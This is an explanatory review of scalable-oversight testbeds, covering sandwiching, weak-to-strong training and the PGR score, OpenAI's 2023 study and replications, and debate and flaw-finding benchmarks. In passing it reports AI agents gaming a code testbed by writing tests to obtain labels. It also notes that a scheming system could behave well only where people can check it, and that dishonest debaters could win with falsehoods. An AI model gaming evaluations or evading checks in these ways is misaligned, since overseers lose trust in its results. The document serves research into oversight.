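# Evaluation tasks for scalable oversight research: design, distribution shift and gaming

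## How weak models stand in for human supervisors

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Supervising here mostly means giving feedback that developers can train on, such as marking an answer right or wrong, or picking the better of two replies. Makers of chat assistants use people's choices to train a reward model, which predicts which reply people prefer, and then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This works while the people giving feedback can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, describes a case where this fails because an assistant has produced a million lines of extremely complicated code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether the program does what the user asked, whether it is safe to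 run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

The volume of AI-written work may overwhelm human reviewers before its difficulty does. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and find that human review of leading open-source AI projects is becoming sparser as output grows. They also know of no documented case in which a leading lab has used a scalable oversight protocol in production. The evidence for these protocols therefore still comes from experiments and depends on the tasks the experimenters chose.

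Researchers score a supervision method by comparing its judgments with correct ones. Where nobody can check the AI's work, there are no correct judgments to compare with, so a useless method could look the same as an excellent one. Researchers therefore choose questions whose answers somebody already knows, hide the answers from the method, and use them only for scoring. The ground truth is the set of labels they treat as correct when scoring. A testbed is a dataset with fixed splits, models, rules and a score, on which people try out supervision methods.

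### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind, based on a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model. They may use any technique that doesn't rely on the experts or anything the experts have written. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and they may not consult clinicians or the medical literature.

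Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts compare the resulting model with one they have carefully supervised themselves. The researchers then revise the technique and repeat the cycle. They hope to find a technique that works on the first attempt without expert correction, because there would be no experts to correct a superhuman system.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways. Their participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and the answer keys of two existing multiple-choice datasets replaced the experts. MMLU consists largely of exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. On MMLU, participants averaged 57% accuracy alone, the model reached 66% with its best prompting, and participants working with the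 model averaged 75%. On QuALITY, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates for expert humans were 90% on MMLU and about 94% on QuALITY.

These results are encouraging, but they come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person from each group whose unaided score beat the model's. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model ran past a single turn. Participants might have improved partly by answering from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepting whatever the model told them. A person who does this can beat both the unaided person and the unaided model without ever catching the model in a mistake, which suggests that scores on a sandwiching task can rise without the skill the designers wanted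 to measure. The advantage shrinks as models come to cover everything the person knows. In their own two studies, Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and found no overall advantage for the simple forms of assistance they tested.

### A small model in place of the person

Experiments on people are slow and expensive. Burns and colleagues proposed an analogy that needs no participants, in which a small, weak language model takes the place of the human supervisor and a larger one takes the place of the superhuman system. Researchers can then test whether the large model learns to do better than the small model that supervises it.

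This work differs from sandwiching in one respect. In a LessWrong essay, Ansh Radhakrishnan distinguishes techniques that strengthen the supervisor, for instance by having two copies of a model argue in front of it, from techniques that help the supervised model generalise correctly from poor labels. But both kinds of technique address the same problem, and researchers can score them in the same way, by withholding the ground truth in some domain and seeing how well each technique does without it.

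The large model usually starts as a base model, which has been trained on a huge collection of writing to predict text but not to follow instructions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions instead of answering. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as a few thousand mathematical solutions marked right or wrong.

1. Divide the labelled training examples into two halves, keeping related ones (two answers to the same question, say) in the same half. Set a separate test set aside.
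2. Fine-tune the small model on the first half, using the ground truth. This is the weak teacher.
3. Run the teacher on the second half and record its predictions. The ground truth for this half stays hidden from the method under test.
4. Fine-tune the large model on the second half, using the teacher's predictions as labels. This is the strong student.
5. Fine-tune another copy of the same large model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling.
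6. Score all three models against the ground truth on the test set, which none of them saw in training.

The teacher is trained on correct answers because it represents a person with real but limited competence. A small model trained this way behaves somewhat like such a person, in that it gets the easier cases right and makes mistakes where its ability runs out. Burns and colleagues point out that these errors are much harder to deal with than random ones because they depend on the question. The ceiling model is used only for measurement. Nobody could train one for a truly superhuman system, because they would lack correct labels.

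In most of these experiments the teacher passes on soft labels, which are probabilities instead of verdicts: "0.7 likely to be correct" where a hard label would be "correct". If *q* is the teacher's probability for an example and *p* the student's, ordinary training pushes down the quantity

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Carried through completely, then, this training would turn the student into a copy of the teacher, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues say as much: with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should yield perfect imitation and no gain. Any improvement depends on the student fitting the labels imperfectly in a helpful way. The hope is that a large model has already picked up, from its reading, something close to the difference between a correct and an incorrect solution, and that a short spell of fine-tuning brings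 out that distinction more readily than it teaches the student the teacher's particular errors. In their experiments students did outperform their teachers almost everywhere, though by widely varying margins.

The method has changed little since. In 2025, for example, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* took at most 20,000 examples per task, split them in half, and trained Qwen-14B on soft labels from one of two much smaller models. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used the same arrangement at Anthropic, with a half-billion-parameter model as the teacher and a four-billion-parameter base model as the student (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). They wanted a wide gap between the two, a teacher that did better than chance, and models small enough that each fine-tuning run took under two hours.

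### Performance gap recovered

The usual score for these experiments is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − teacher score) / (ceiling score − teacher score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 66% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 6 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.30. A student that did no better than its teacher would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling would score 1. Values outside that range also occur. A student at 56% would have a PGR of −0.20, and a student can also score above the ceiling, which is only the result of another training run. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) reports a number of such cases and notes that the ratio can become extreme when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small.

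PGR divides the student's gain by the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, which puts different tasks on one scale. A gain of 6 points recovers 75% of the gap if the teacher and the ceiling are 8 points apart, but only 15% if they are 40 apart. PGR does not measure absolute performance. The student in the example still gets a third of the questions wrong, and even with a PGR of 1 it would get a fifth of them wrong. PGR also depends on how well the researchers trained the ceiling model, since a poorly trained one is easier to match. When Burns and colleagues gave a student an extra stage of training, they gave the ceiling model the same stage before comparing the two.

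### Why the questions have two answers

Most of the testbeds use questions with two possible answers, such as whether a solution is correct, whether a program works, or whether reply A is better than reply B. Researchers can turn almost any dataset with an answer key into this form. A multiple-choice question becomes several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer and a label for whether that answer is right. Burns and colleagues converted 22 language datasets this way. For multiple-choice datasets, they kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers per question. Where one label made up more than 55% of a dataset, they discarded items at random until the two labels were equally common.

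With balanced labels, guessing scores 50% on every task, so a teacher that scores 52% has learned almost nothing. Scoring only requires comparing two lists of labels, so there is no judge of essay quality for a fluent but wrong answer to win over. Researchers also do not have to recruit participants, and they can learn within hours whether an idea works. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study by Wen and colleagues, says the problem suited automation because it had a single objective score, and concedes that most alignment problems are far less neat.

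Yes-or-no tasks test only whether a model can judge an answer that came from elsewhere, while supervisors will mostly worry about systems that write the proof, program or advice themselves. A well-trained judge could serve as a reward model for training a second model, but the second model might find replies that score well because of the judge's mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured how accurate their reward models were but did not train a second model against them, so they left open whether the reward models would hold up under that pressure. Their chess puzzles required the model to produce a move, but they left complicated generative tasks to later work.

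Some researchers have tried sandwiching on open-ended work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts direct a model that writes product requirement documents, which set out what a piece of software should do. These users cannot fully state what they want or reliably check what they get, which is much closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant to address. The measure of success is how close they come to the result under expert supervision, and making that comparison takes far more work than matching labels.

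Even within the two-answer format, results may be too optimistic. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so language models have in effect been trained on them. Burns and colleagues worry that superhuman abilities might be harder to elicit than the ones they tested, because their models had trained on plenty of text by people who could do the tasks, and no such text would exist for superhuman abilities. They also suspect that future models, trained on so much human writing, will imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than today's large models imitate a small model's. Radhakrishnan adds that a system scheming against its overseers could probably tell which domains people can check and behave well only in those.

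### Test splits, shortcuts and gaming

An in-distribution test uses unseen examples from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ in source, style or difficulty. The out-of-distribution test shows whether a student has learned a criterion that carries over to new data or only patterns specific to one dataset. Le and colleagues found that students can do well in-distribution and still transfer poorly. Wen and colleagues built both tests into each of their testbeds. For code, they trained and tested in-distribution on easy to medium programming problems and took harder problems from the same collection for the out-of-distribution test.

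A held-out task is a whole task or dataset that researchers do not touch while they develop a method. It guards against the effects of hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise the score. After enough rounds, the method may suit that one test and little else. Burns and colleagues checked their student models against the ground truth many times during development, so they held out about half of their language tasks and their largest model.

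A shortcut is a pattern in a dataset that lets a method predict the labels without the ability the task is meant to test. In the mathematics testbed of Wen and colleagues, the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so counting answers could replace checking the reasoning. Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the score in ways the designers meant to exclude. On the same study's code testbed, AI agents obtained the labels without using the teacher or the student, by writing tests for the programs and running them. Out-of-distribution tests offer limited protection, since Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and code datasets also scored well on the out-of-distribution questions. They advise trying any method that agents discover on entirely new datasets.

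## OpenAI's 2023 tasks: language datasets, chess and chat preferences

Testing supervision methods on a weak teacher and a strong student goes back to a study OpenAI published in December 2023. Burns and colleagues ran the procedure on 22 public language datasets, chess puzzles, and the private preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students often did far better than their teachers on the language datasets but only slightly better on the chat preferences, where the technique that helped most with language did not help.

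The models all came from the GPT-4 family and had the same general architecture and pretraining data. GPT-4 was the largest, and its pretraining took roughly ten million times as much computation as the smallest model's. The family does not include GPT-2 itself, so a "GPT-2-level" teacher in the study is a small model from the GPT-4 family.

### Turning datasets into yes-or-no questions

The language datasets include tests of reading comprehension, common sense, school science, moral judgement and the mood of tweets. One dataset labelled statements as following from a passage, contradicting it or doing neither. The team merged the last two labels to make it a yes-or-no question.

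Multiple-choice questions needed more work. Suppose a science dataset asks which gas plants absorb during photosynthesis and offers four answers. The rule in the study's appendix turns that question into four items:

| Question | Proposed answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Which gas do plants absorb during photosynthesis? | Carbon dioxide | 1 |
| Which gas do plants absorb during photosynthesis? | Oxygen | 0 |
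| Which gas do plants absorb during photosynthesis? | Nitrogen | 0 |
| Which gas do plants absorb during photosynthesis? | Helium | 0 |

If all four answers were kept, a model could score 75% by answering 0 every time. The team balanced the labels within each question, so carbon dioxide is kept with only one of the other three gases. The conversion also changes the task slightly, because the model sees and judges one answer at a time, while someone sitting an exam can compare the four options and rule some out.

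The chess puzzles, from the website Lichess, use a different format. The model reads the moves that led to a position and must write the best next move. Each puzzle has only one right answer, and random guessing almost never finds it. The teacher gives the student only its most likely move, without a probability. The teacher was trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000, and the test used 5,000.

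In the chat preference data, each example contains a conversation, two possible replies and a record of which reply a human labeller preferred. The model gives each reply a score, *s*₁ or *s*₂, and the difference between the scores determines the probability that people prefer the second reply:

1 / (1 + exp(*s*₁ − *s*₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point for the second reply gives about 0.73. This task is the closest to what AI companies do, since a model trained this way is a reward model. Its ground truth is also the least like an answer key, because it consists of people's choices. Accuracies ranged narrowly, from about 60% to 72%. Outsiders cannot repeat this part of the study because OpenAI kept both the data and the models private.

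### How the conclusion depended on the task

With plain fine-tuning on the teacher's labels, the three tasks gave quite different pictures. (The study reports PGR as a percentage.)

| | Language datasets | Chess puzzles | Chat preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR with plain fine-tuning | Above 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | Near zero with the smallest teachers; sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% |
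| Effect of a larger student on PGR | Rises | Falls | Little change |
| What helped most | Confidence loss | Going through models of intermediate size | Extra training on the conversations themselves |

The confidence loss lets the student stick to its own opinion when it disagrees with the teacher. In plain fine-tuning, the student's target for each example is the teacher's probability *q*. The confidence loss replaces it with

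(1 − α)*q* + α*h*,

where *h* is the student's own current verdict, rounded to 1 or 0, and α determines how much that verdict counts. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 0.3 chance of being correct while the student leans towards "correct". With α at 0.5, the target becomes 0.65, so training now pushes the student towards its own view. The team raised α gradually during the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

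With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. On some datasets, a teacher with around 60% accuracy produced a student with almost 90%. The loss made results slightly worse for smaller students, and Burns and colleagues said in a February 2024 talk that it also hurt results on two or three of the 22 datasets. Even a PGR of nearly 80% leaves a lot of ability unused. According to OpenAI's summary, a GPT-4 student trained this way by a GPT-2-level teacher typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

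The way the team built the datasets helped this method somewhat. To round the student's predictions, the team set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as correct, which makes sense only if half of the answers are correct. They report that this step made little difference on most datasets but a significant one in a few, and that confidence losses worked poorly when one label was much more common than the other. For such data, they suggest estimating the proportion of correct answers from the teacher's predictions, which would bring in the teacher's mistakes.

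For chess, the team tried a chain in which each model taught a slightly larger one, from the smallest up to the final student. Plain fine-tuning worked on chess when teacher and student were close in size, so several small steps did much better than one large step. The same method brought only small gains on the language datasets and none on the chat preferences.

On the chat preferences, the team first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which reply people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. The student may still have had some help from better supervisors, because people or stronger models could have written some of the replies.

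The language datasets alone would have suggested that a small change to the training objective recovers most of what a strong model can do. The chess puzzles alone would have suggested that weak supervision gets worse as the student grows, and the chat preferences alone that it barely works. From all three sets of results, Burns and colleagues cautiously concluded that their methods prove improvement is possible, but that none works everywhere and ordinary human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. In the version of the study presented at a 2024 conference, they suggested that base models may have no ready-made internal notion of which reply is better, although they may have one of whether a science answer is true. In their talk that February, they said they did not really understand the difference.

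### Held-out datasets and the value of seeing the answers

The team developed these methods against the ground truth, but they tuned the settings only on smaller models and eight of the language datasets, holding out GPT-4 and the other half or so of the datasets. The confidence loss also worked well on GPT-4 and most of the held-out datasets, so its success is unlikely to depend on some peculiarity of the eight used for tuning.

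The held-out datasets have the same yes-or-no format and even balance of labels as the others, so they could not expose a method that relies on either. For chess and chat preferences, the team held out the largest model but no separate dataset. Readers also cannot identify the two or three language datasets on which the confidence loss did harm, because the study's graphs replace dataset names with numbers for confidentiality.

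One experiment measured how much a method can gain from access to the ground-truth answers. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, sometimes well before the student had seen every training example once. The student first learned the task, then increasingly learned the teacher's mistakes. Training would ideally stop at the peak, but finding the peak requires those answers.

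The team found the best stopping point anyway, and openly called this cheating. On the language datasets, stopping there raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. It also raised PGR by 10 points over a legitimate alternative, which is to stop when the student best matches the teacher's labels on a separate set of examples. On chat preferences, the gain over training to the end was about 5 points. These figures may be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy measurements is partly the result of luck.

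Here the answers affected only when training stopped. The student, the teacher's labels and the training method stayed the same, yet the gain on the language datasets was about as large as plain fine-tuning's entire gain on the chat preferences. A 10-point improvement in PGR is therefore weak evidence for a new method if its inventors used the test score to decide when to stop training or to make similar choices.

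The main results also don't show how students handle unfamiliar questions, because each student was tested on items from the dataset it had trained on. The appendix partly addresses this by testing easy-to-hard generalisation, using correct labels and no weak teacher. Lichess rates each puzzle's difficulty based on how well people do on it. The team trained models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which varied between 800 and 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. These models did well on the full test set, but on the hard puzzles they did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The language datasets have no such ratings, so the team called an example hard if only large models got it right. Adding harder examples to the training data generally raised accuracy, although large models often did well after training on easy ones alone. A student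 may therefore have trouble with hard questions even when all its training labels are correct.

### What the student already knew

The study names two main differences between its experiments and supervising a superhuman system, both of which could make its results look too good. One, which it calls pretraining leakage, is that the models had already read human work on the tasks. GPT-4's pretraining data very probably included simple science questions like those in the tests. It also contained chess games by fairly strong players, though these record the moves people made rather than the best ones available.

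This leads to an objection to the headline result, which is that the weak teacher may contribute very little if GPT-4 can answer the questions when simply asked. PGR would not show this, because it takes the teacher's score as the starting point. In their talk, Burns and colleagues gave an example where the GPT-2-level teacher scores about 62% and the ceiling is about 90%. If GPT-4 could reach 80% from a one-line instruction with no teacher, that would already be a PGR of 64%.

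The study's test of prompting partly supports the objection. On seven of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues gave the models either an instruction alone or an instruction with five worked examples. Most models did poorly, but accuracy rose steeply with size. On many tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them on the full set of correct labels. Accuracy dropped when the teacher supplied the five labels, but for the largest students it still matched or beat plain fine-tuning on thousands of the teacher's labels. The team accepts that this knowledge is fairly easy to draw out of the largest models.

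However, prompting was much worse than fine-tuning for small and medium-sized students, and fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally beat it for the largest. The five-example test with correct labels also relied on five answers known to be right, which a supervisor of a superhuman system might not have. OpenAI's researchers would add that drawing out existing knowledge is the whole aim. But the objection does show that a PGR figure needs a second baseline beside it, the strong model's score with no supervision. In chess, some students of very weak teachers played worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

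The team used images to test whether the effect survives without leakage. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for two newer models that had learned from images alone, without category labels. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other 64.2% against 74.9%, giving PGRs of 58% and 42%. So students can outperform their teachers without having seen the correct labels in pretraining. However, classifying photographs is very different from judging code or advice, and the team trained only a simple classifier on top of each student, which may have limited how closely the students could copy AlexNet's errors.

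Later work confirms that pretraining matters but does not settle how. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two open model families. Only the later snapshots beat their teachers, and the transition was fairly sharp. This fits the idea that the student draws on what it has already learned, but longer pretraining provides both more test-like questions and better general concepts, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

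### How easily a student can copy its teacher

Burns and colleagues call the other difference imitation saliency. A superhuman system may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copies a small model's. The students in the study agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they shared some of their teachers' errors. This need not mean copying, as both models may find the same question hard. To the team's surprise, larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did. That result is encouraging, but it may not hold when people supervise a system that knows their habits well.

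The team then made copying as easy as possible by ending every question with a line that gave the teacher's verdict and asked for the student's own. The student could now match its training labels perfectly by repeating that verdict. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, and the confidence loss still helped on several datasets. But the questions and the teacher's accuracy hadn't changed, so the drop came entirely from how easy the teacher was to predict.

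The pattern of the teacher's mistakes matters for the same reason. In another experiment, the team made artificial teachers by flipping some of the correct labels, leaving each as accurate as a real weak model. One teacher was wrong at random, another on the longest questions, and others where the strong model was most or least confident. PGR varied enormously among them. Random mistakes are the easiest to overcome because they have no pattern for the student to learn, so a testbed that imitates human error by flipping labels at random would make almost any method look good.

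Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ran weak-to-strong training on 15 datasets with 12 pairs of models and found that students gained more on tasks where they and their teachers tended to make different mistakes. They argue that a teacher can pass on knowledge that the student lacks. If so, a student could exceed the strong ceiling, which measures only what the strong model can do by itself with correct labels. They also found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they improve, so results from one pair of models may not hold for the next.

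### EleutherAI's replication

OpenAI's models were private, so other researchers had to find out whether the effect was specific to the GPT-4 family. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the language experiments with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the student. It used the original study's datasets and a few others, 25 in all. It measured performance by the chance that a model ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, rather than by accuracy.

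On four of the 25 datasets, the teacher, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999, so there was no gap to recover. Three of these four test moral judgement. Near-perfect scores on moral judgement are odd for such a small model, and a shortcut in the data would explain them, but EleutherAI simply left the four datasets out of its other results. On the remaining 21, the student always beat its teacher.

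Most of the attempts to improve on plain fine-tuning failed. EleutherAI had the trained student relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. It did this twice, without consistent gains. It also trained simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activity and used them to correct the teacher's labels or discard suspicious ones. This usually did worse than leaving the labels alone.

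The confidence loss beat the standard loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the differences varied so much in size that neither of two statistical tests found a significant effect (*p* = 0.135 and 0.079). This does not contradict OpenAI's result. EleutherAI points out that in the original study the confidence loss also made little difference between models of about these sizes, and that the large gains came with much bigger students. A team that tested the method only on small open models would have had little reason to pursue it.

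EleutherAI suggests that one reason for its negative results may be that plain fine-tuning already brings out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It also stresses how much the results varied between datasets. Someone supervising a superhuman model could not assume that the model had generalised as intended, and would need some labels more reliable than ordinary human judgment to check whether it had.

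## Two-answer questions for testing debate and flaw-finding

Another line of research tries to improve the supervisor's judgments themselves by helping a weak judge while it decides. The questions again have two possible answers, but the researchers score the judge and don't train a student.

The help usually comes as a debate or a critique. In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and the judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. In a critique, a model lists the flaws in a single piece of work. Both methods depend on mistakes being easier to recognise when someone points them out than to find alone.

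A test of debate or flaw-finding needs a judge who would do badly without help. Researchers have mostly arranged this by hiding information from the judge that the helper can see, or by choosing a judge less capable than the helper. Debate has looked much better in tests that hide information than in tests that use less capable judges.

### Hiding the story from the judge

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used QuALITY, the story-comprehension dataset also used in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge could read none of it. Because this was the judge's only disadvantage, the same model, GPT-4-Turbo, could serve as both debater and judge.

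The team used science-fiction stories, which judges were unlikely to know. They kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and fewer than half of those given 45 seconds had. Then they cut the four options to the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Each debate lasted three rounds. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

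One comparison was consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Half the time, the researchers gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
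| The full story | at least 89% | 92.5% |

The 89% comes from the QuALITY paper, in which people answered a less strictly filtered set of questions. By a measure analogous to PGR, debate closed about 60% of the gap between a model judge with no help and one that could read the story.

The team also made the models more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is promising for debate, because training models to win debates would also push them to be more persuasive.

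However, much of the benefit may have come from the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues found that, compared with having both quotations and arguments, model judges did better with the quotations alone and worse with the arguments alone. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that extra rounds of debate did not help on QuALITY, so the debaters' replies to each other may have contributed little. They doubt that people supervising a superhuman system would have anything like the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues concede that without one, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

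### Judges with less skill

A judge who hasn't seen the story is missing facts, which a debater can supply in a sentence or two. The judge can then reason from them as well as anyone. But a judge who can't follow a proof may already have the whole proof, and another argument about it helps only if the judge can follow that argument.

Kenton and colleagues saw this happen on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. They read 12 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer, and traced 11 of the mistakes to the judge's faulty logic. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge had failed to make use of it.

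Khan and colleagues had already tried debate without hidden information. Debate between GPT-4 debaters, with the weaker Claude 2 as judge, did not improve on Claude 2's own answers to the exam questions in MMLU. With GPT-4 in every role, debate lowered accuracy on nine of ten datasets. A judge that knows something about the question can ignore the debate, which cannot happen when only the debaters have the story.

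Another problem with these datasets would have made debate look better than it was. Models trained to be honest often gave up when told to defend a wrong answer in mathematics, for example by admitting the error in their own solution. If a debater always concedes when assigned the wrong answer, the judge gets a perfect score, but the method would be useless if the debater did not already know the answer. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend improving debaters according to how often they win from both sides, rather than by the judge's accuracy.

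Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two kinds of gap on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. In five others, the judge and debaters had the same information. These five covered school mathematics, logic, exam subjects, common misconceptions and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The ninth task used questions with images. One of the three hidden-article tasks also used GPQA but gave only the debaters an expert's explanation of the answer, so the same questions could test both kinds of gap.

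Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strengths judged. Debate beat consultancy on both groups of text tasks. That is a low bar, since the consultant was wrong half the time, and the more telling comparison is with a judge who just answers the question:

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden | Debate against answering alone, same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
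| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Even on the hidden-article tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article. On the tasks where judge and debaters had the same information, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but able to follow them. Debate helped them little or not at all. A researcher who had tested only on QuALITY would have expected debate to help much more. Kenton and colleagues remain hopeful, partly because nobody had trained these models to judge debates, whereas ordinary training gives them much more practice at answering questions.

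They also tested having the strong model argue for its own answer, as a real assistant would. That answer was correct 84% of the time on the text tasks with equal information. Judges who heard only this model mostly agreed with it, even when it was wrong. When a second model argued the other side, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones, and overall accuracy was about the same or lower. So the better-scoring arrangement depends partly on how often the strong model argues for the right answer, and a testbed that assigns sides at random fixes that figure at 50%.

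The choice of judge also seems to matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) kept the debaters the same and varied the judges, who included people without expertise in the subject. The people corrected their judgments through debate, but the weaker AI models did not. Experiments with model judges may therefore underestimate how much debate can help human judges.

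*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to model judges, but on a narrower task. The judge sees a problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, reads a critic's argument about the answer, and decides whether to reward it. The paper also describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which found that debate had the highest success rate of four oversight games for a given difference in skill. In all four, success fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

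### Marking where the mistake is

In all these experiments, a judge who rejects a wrong answer gets full credit whatever the reason. Suppose a solution goes wrong at step 4, but the judge rejects it because of an imagined error in step 2. The verdict matches the answer key even though the judge missed the real mistake, and a judge that imagines errors may also reject correct solutions.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with five datasets of long solutions and arguments in which experts had marked the errors. One dataset, CELS, includes questions on Lojban, an invented language whose grammar a computer program can check.

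| Dataset | Material | Where the flaws come from | What experts marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians assessed each answer and described its problems |
| Modified TheoremQA | Worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 inserted an error | The research team checked the error and its location |
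| GPQA Diamond Plus | Solutions to very hard science questions | GPT-4 drafted a deceptive solution, which experts usually made subtler | The first wrong step |
| Python650 | Programs for competition problems | GPT-4 inserted a bug | Two programmers judged each program, and the arguments for and against it |
| CELS | Arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | Models argued for both answers | At least two experts reviewed every sentence |

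The team often chose examples that would fool a model. For Adversarial MedQA they picked questions so that GPT-4 was wrong on 80% of them, and for Python650 they kept bugs that GPT-4 had inserted and then failed to detect. The experts on the science questions, most of whom had PhDs, were told to write errors that a non-expert with internet access would miss.

Even experts found it hard to establish the ground truth. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could look things up, yet each agreed with the official answer on only 51% to 59% of them. The team flagged 97 of the 319 questions as unreliable because neither clinician had chosen the official answer. In Python650, GPT-4's arguments for the correct verdict contained problems in 323 of 648 cases, and grading by the verdict alone would have counted those arguments as successes.

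Knowing where the errors are also helps researchers explain why a method fails. If debate becomes less accurate on harder questions, the judges may be struggling to follow, or the debaters may be turning to plausible falsehoods because these now win. The second is more worrying because training would then reward dishonesty. Researchers can't tell the two apart from accuracy alone, but if the errors are marked, they can check whether the winning debater pointed to a real flaw.

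For the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on telling correct work from flawed work and on identifying the error in flawed work. They scored the first task with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model accepts most of the correct solutions and few of the flawed ones. The table compares the best model's score on each task with that of human experts.

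| Material | Correct or flawed (F1): model / experts | Error identified: model / experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 0.94 / 0.55 | 80% / 34% |
| Hard science solutions | 0.80 / not tested | 69% / not tested |
| Mathematics and science solutions | 0.87 / not tested | 87% / not tested |
| Programs | 0.98 / 0.98 | not tested |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 / 0.89 | 77% / 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | not tested | 40% / 26% |
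| Law | 0.90 / 0.91 | 82% / 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 / 0.92 | 87% / 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 / 0.94 | 82% / 85% |

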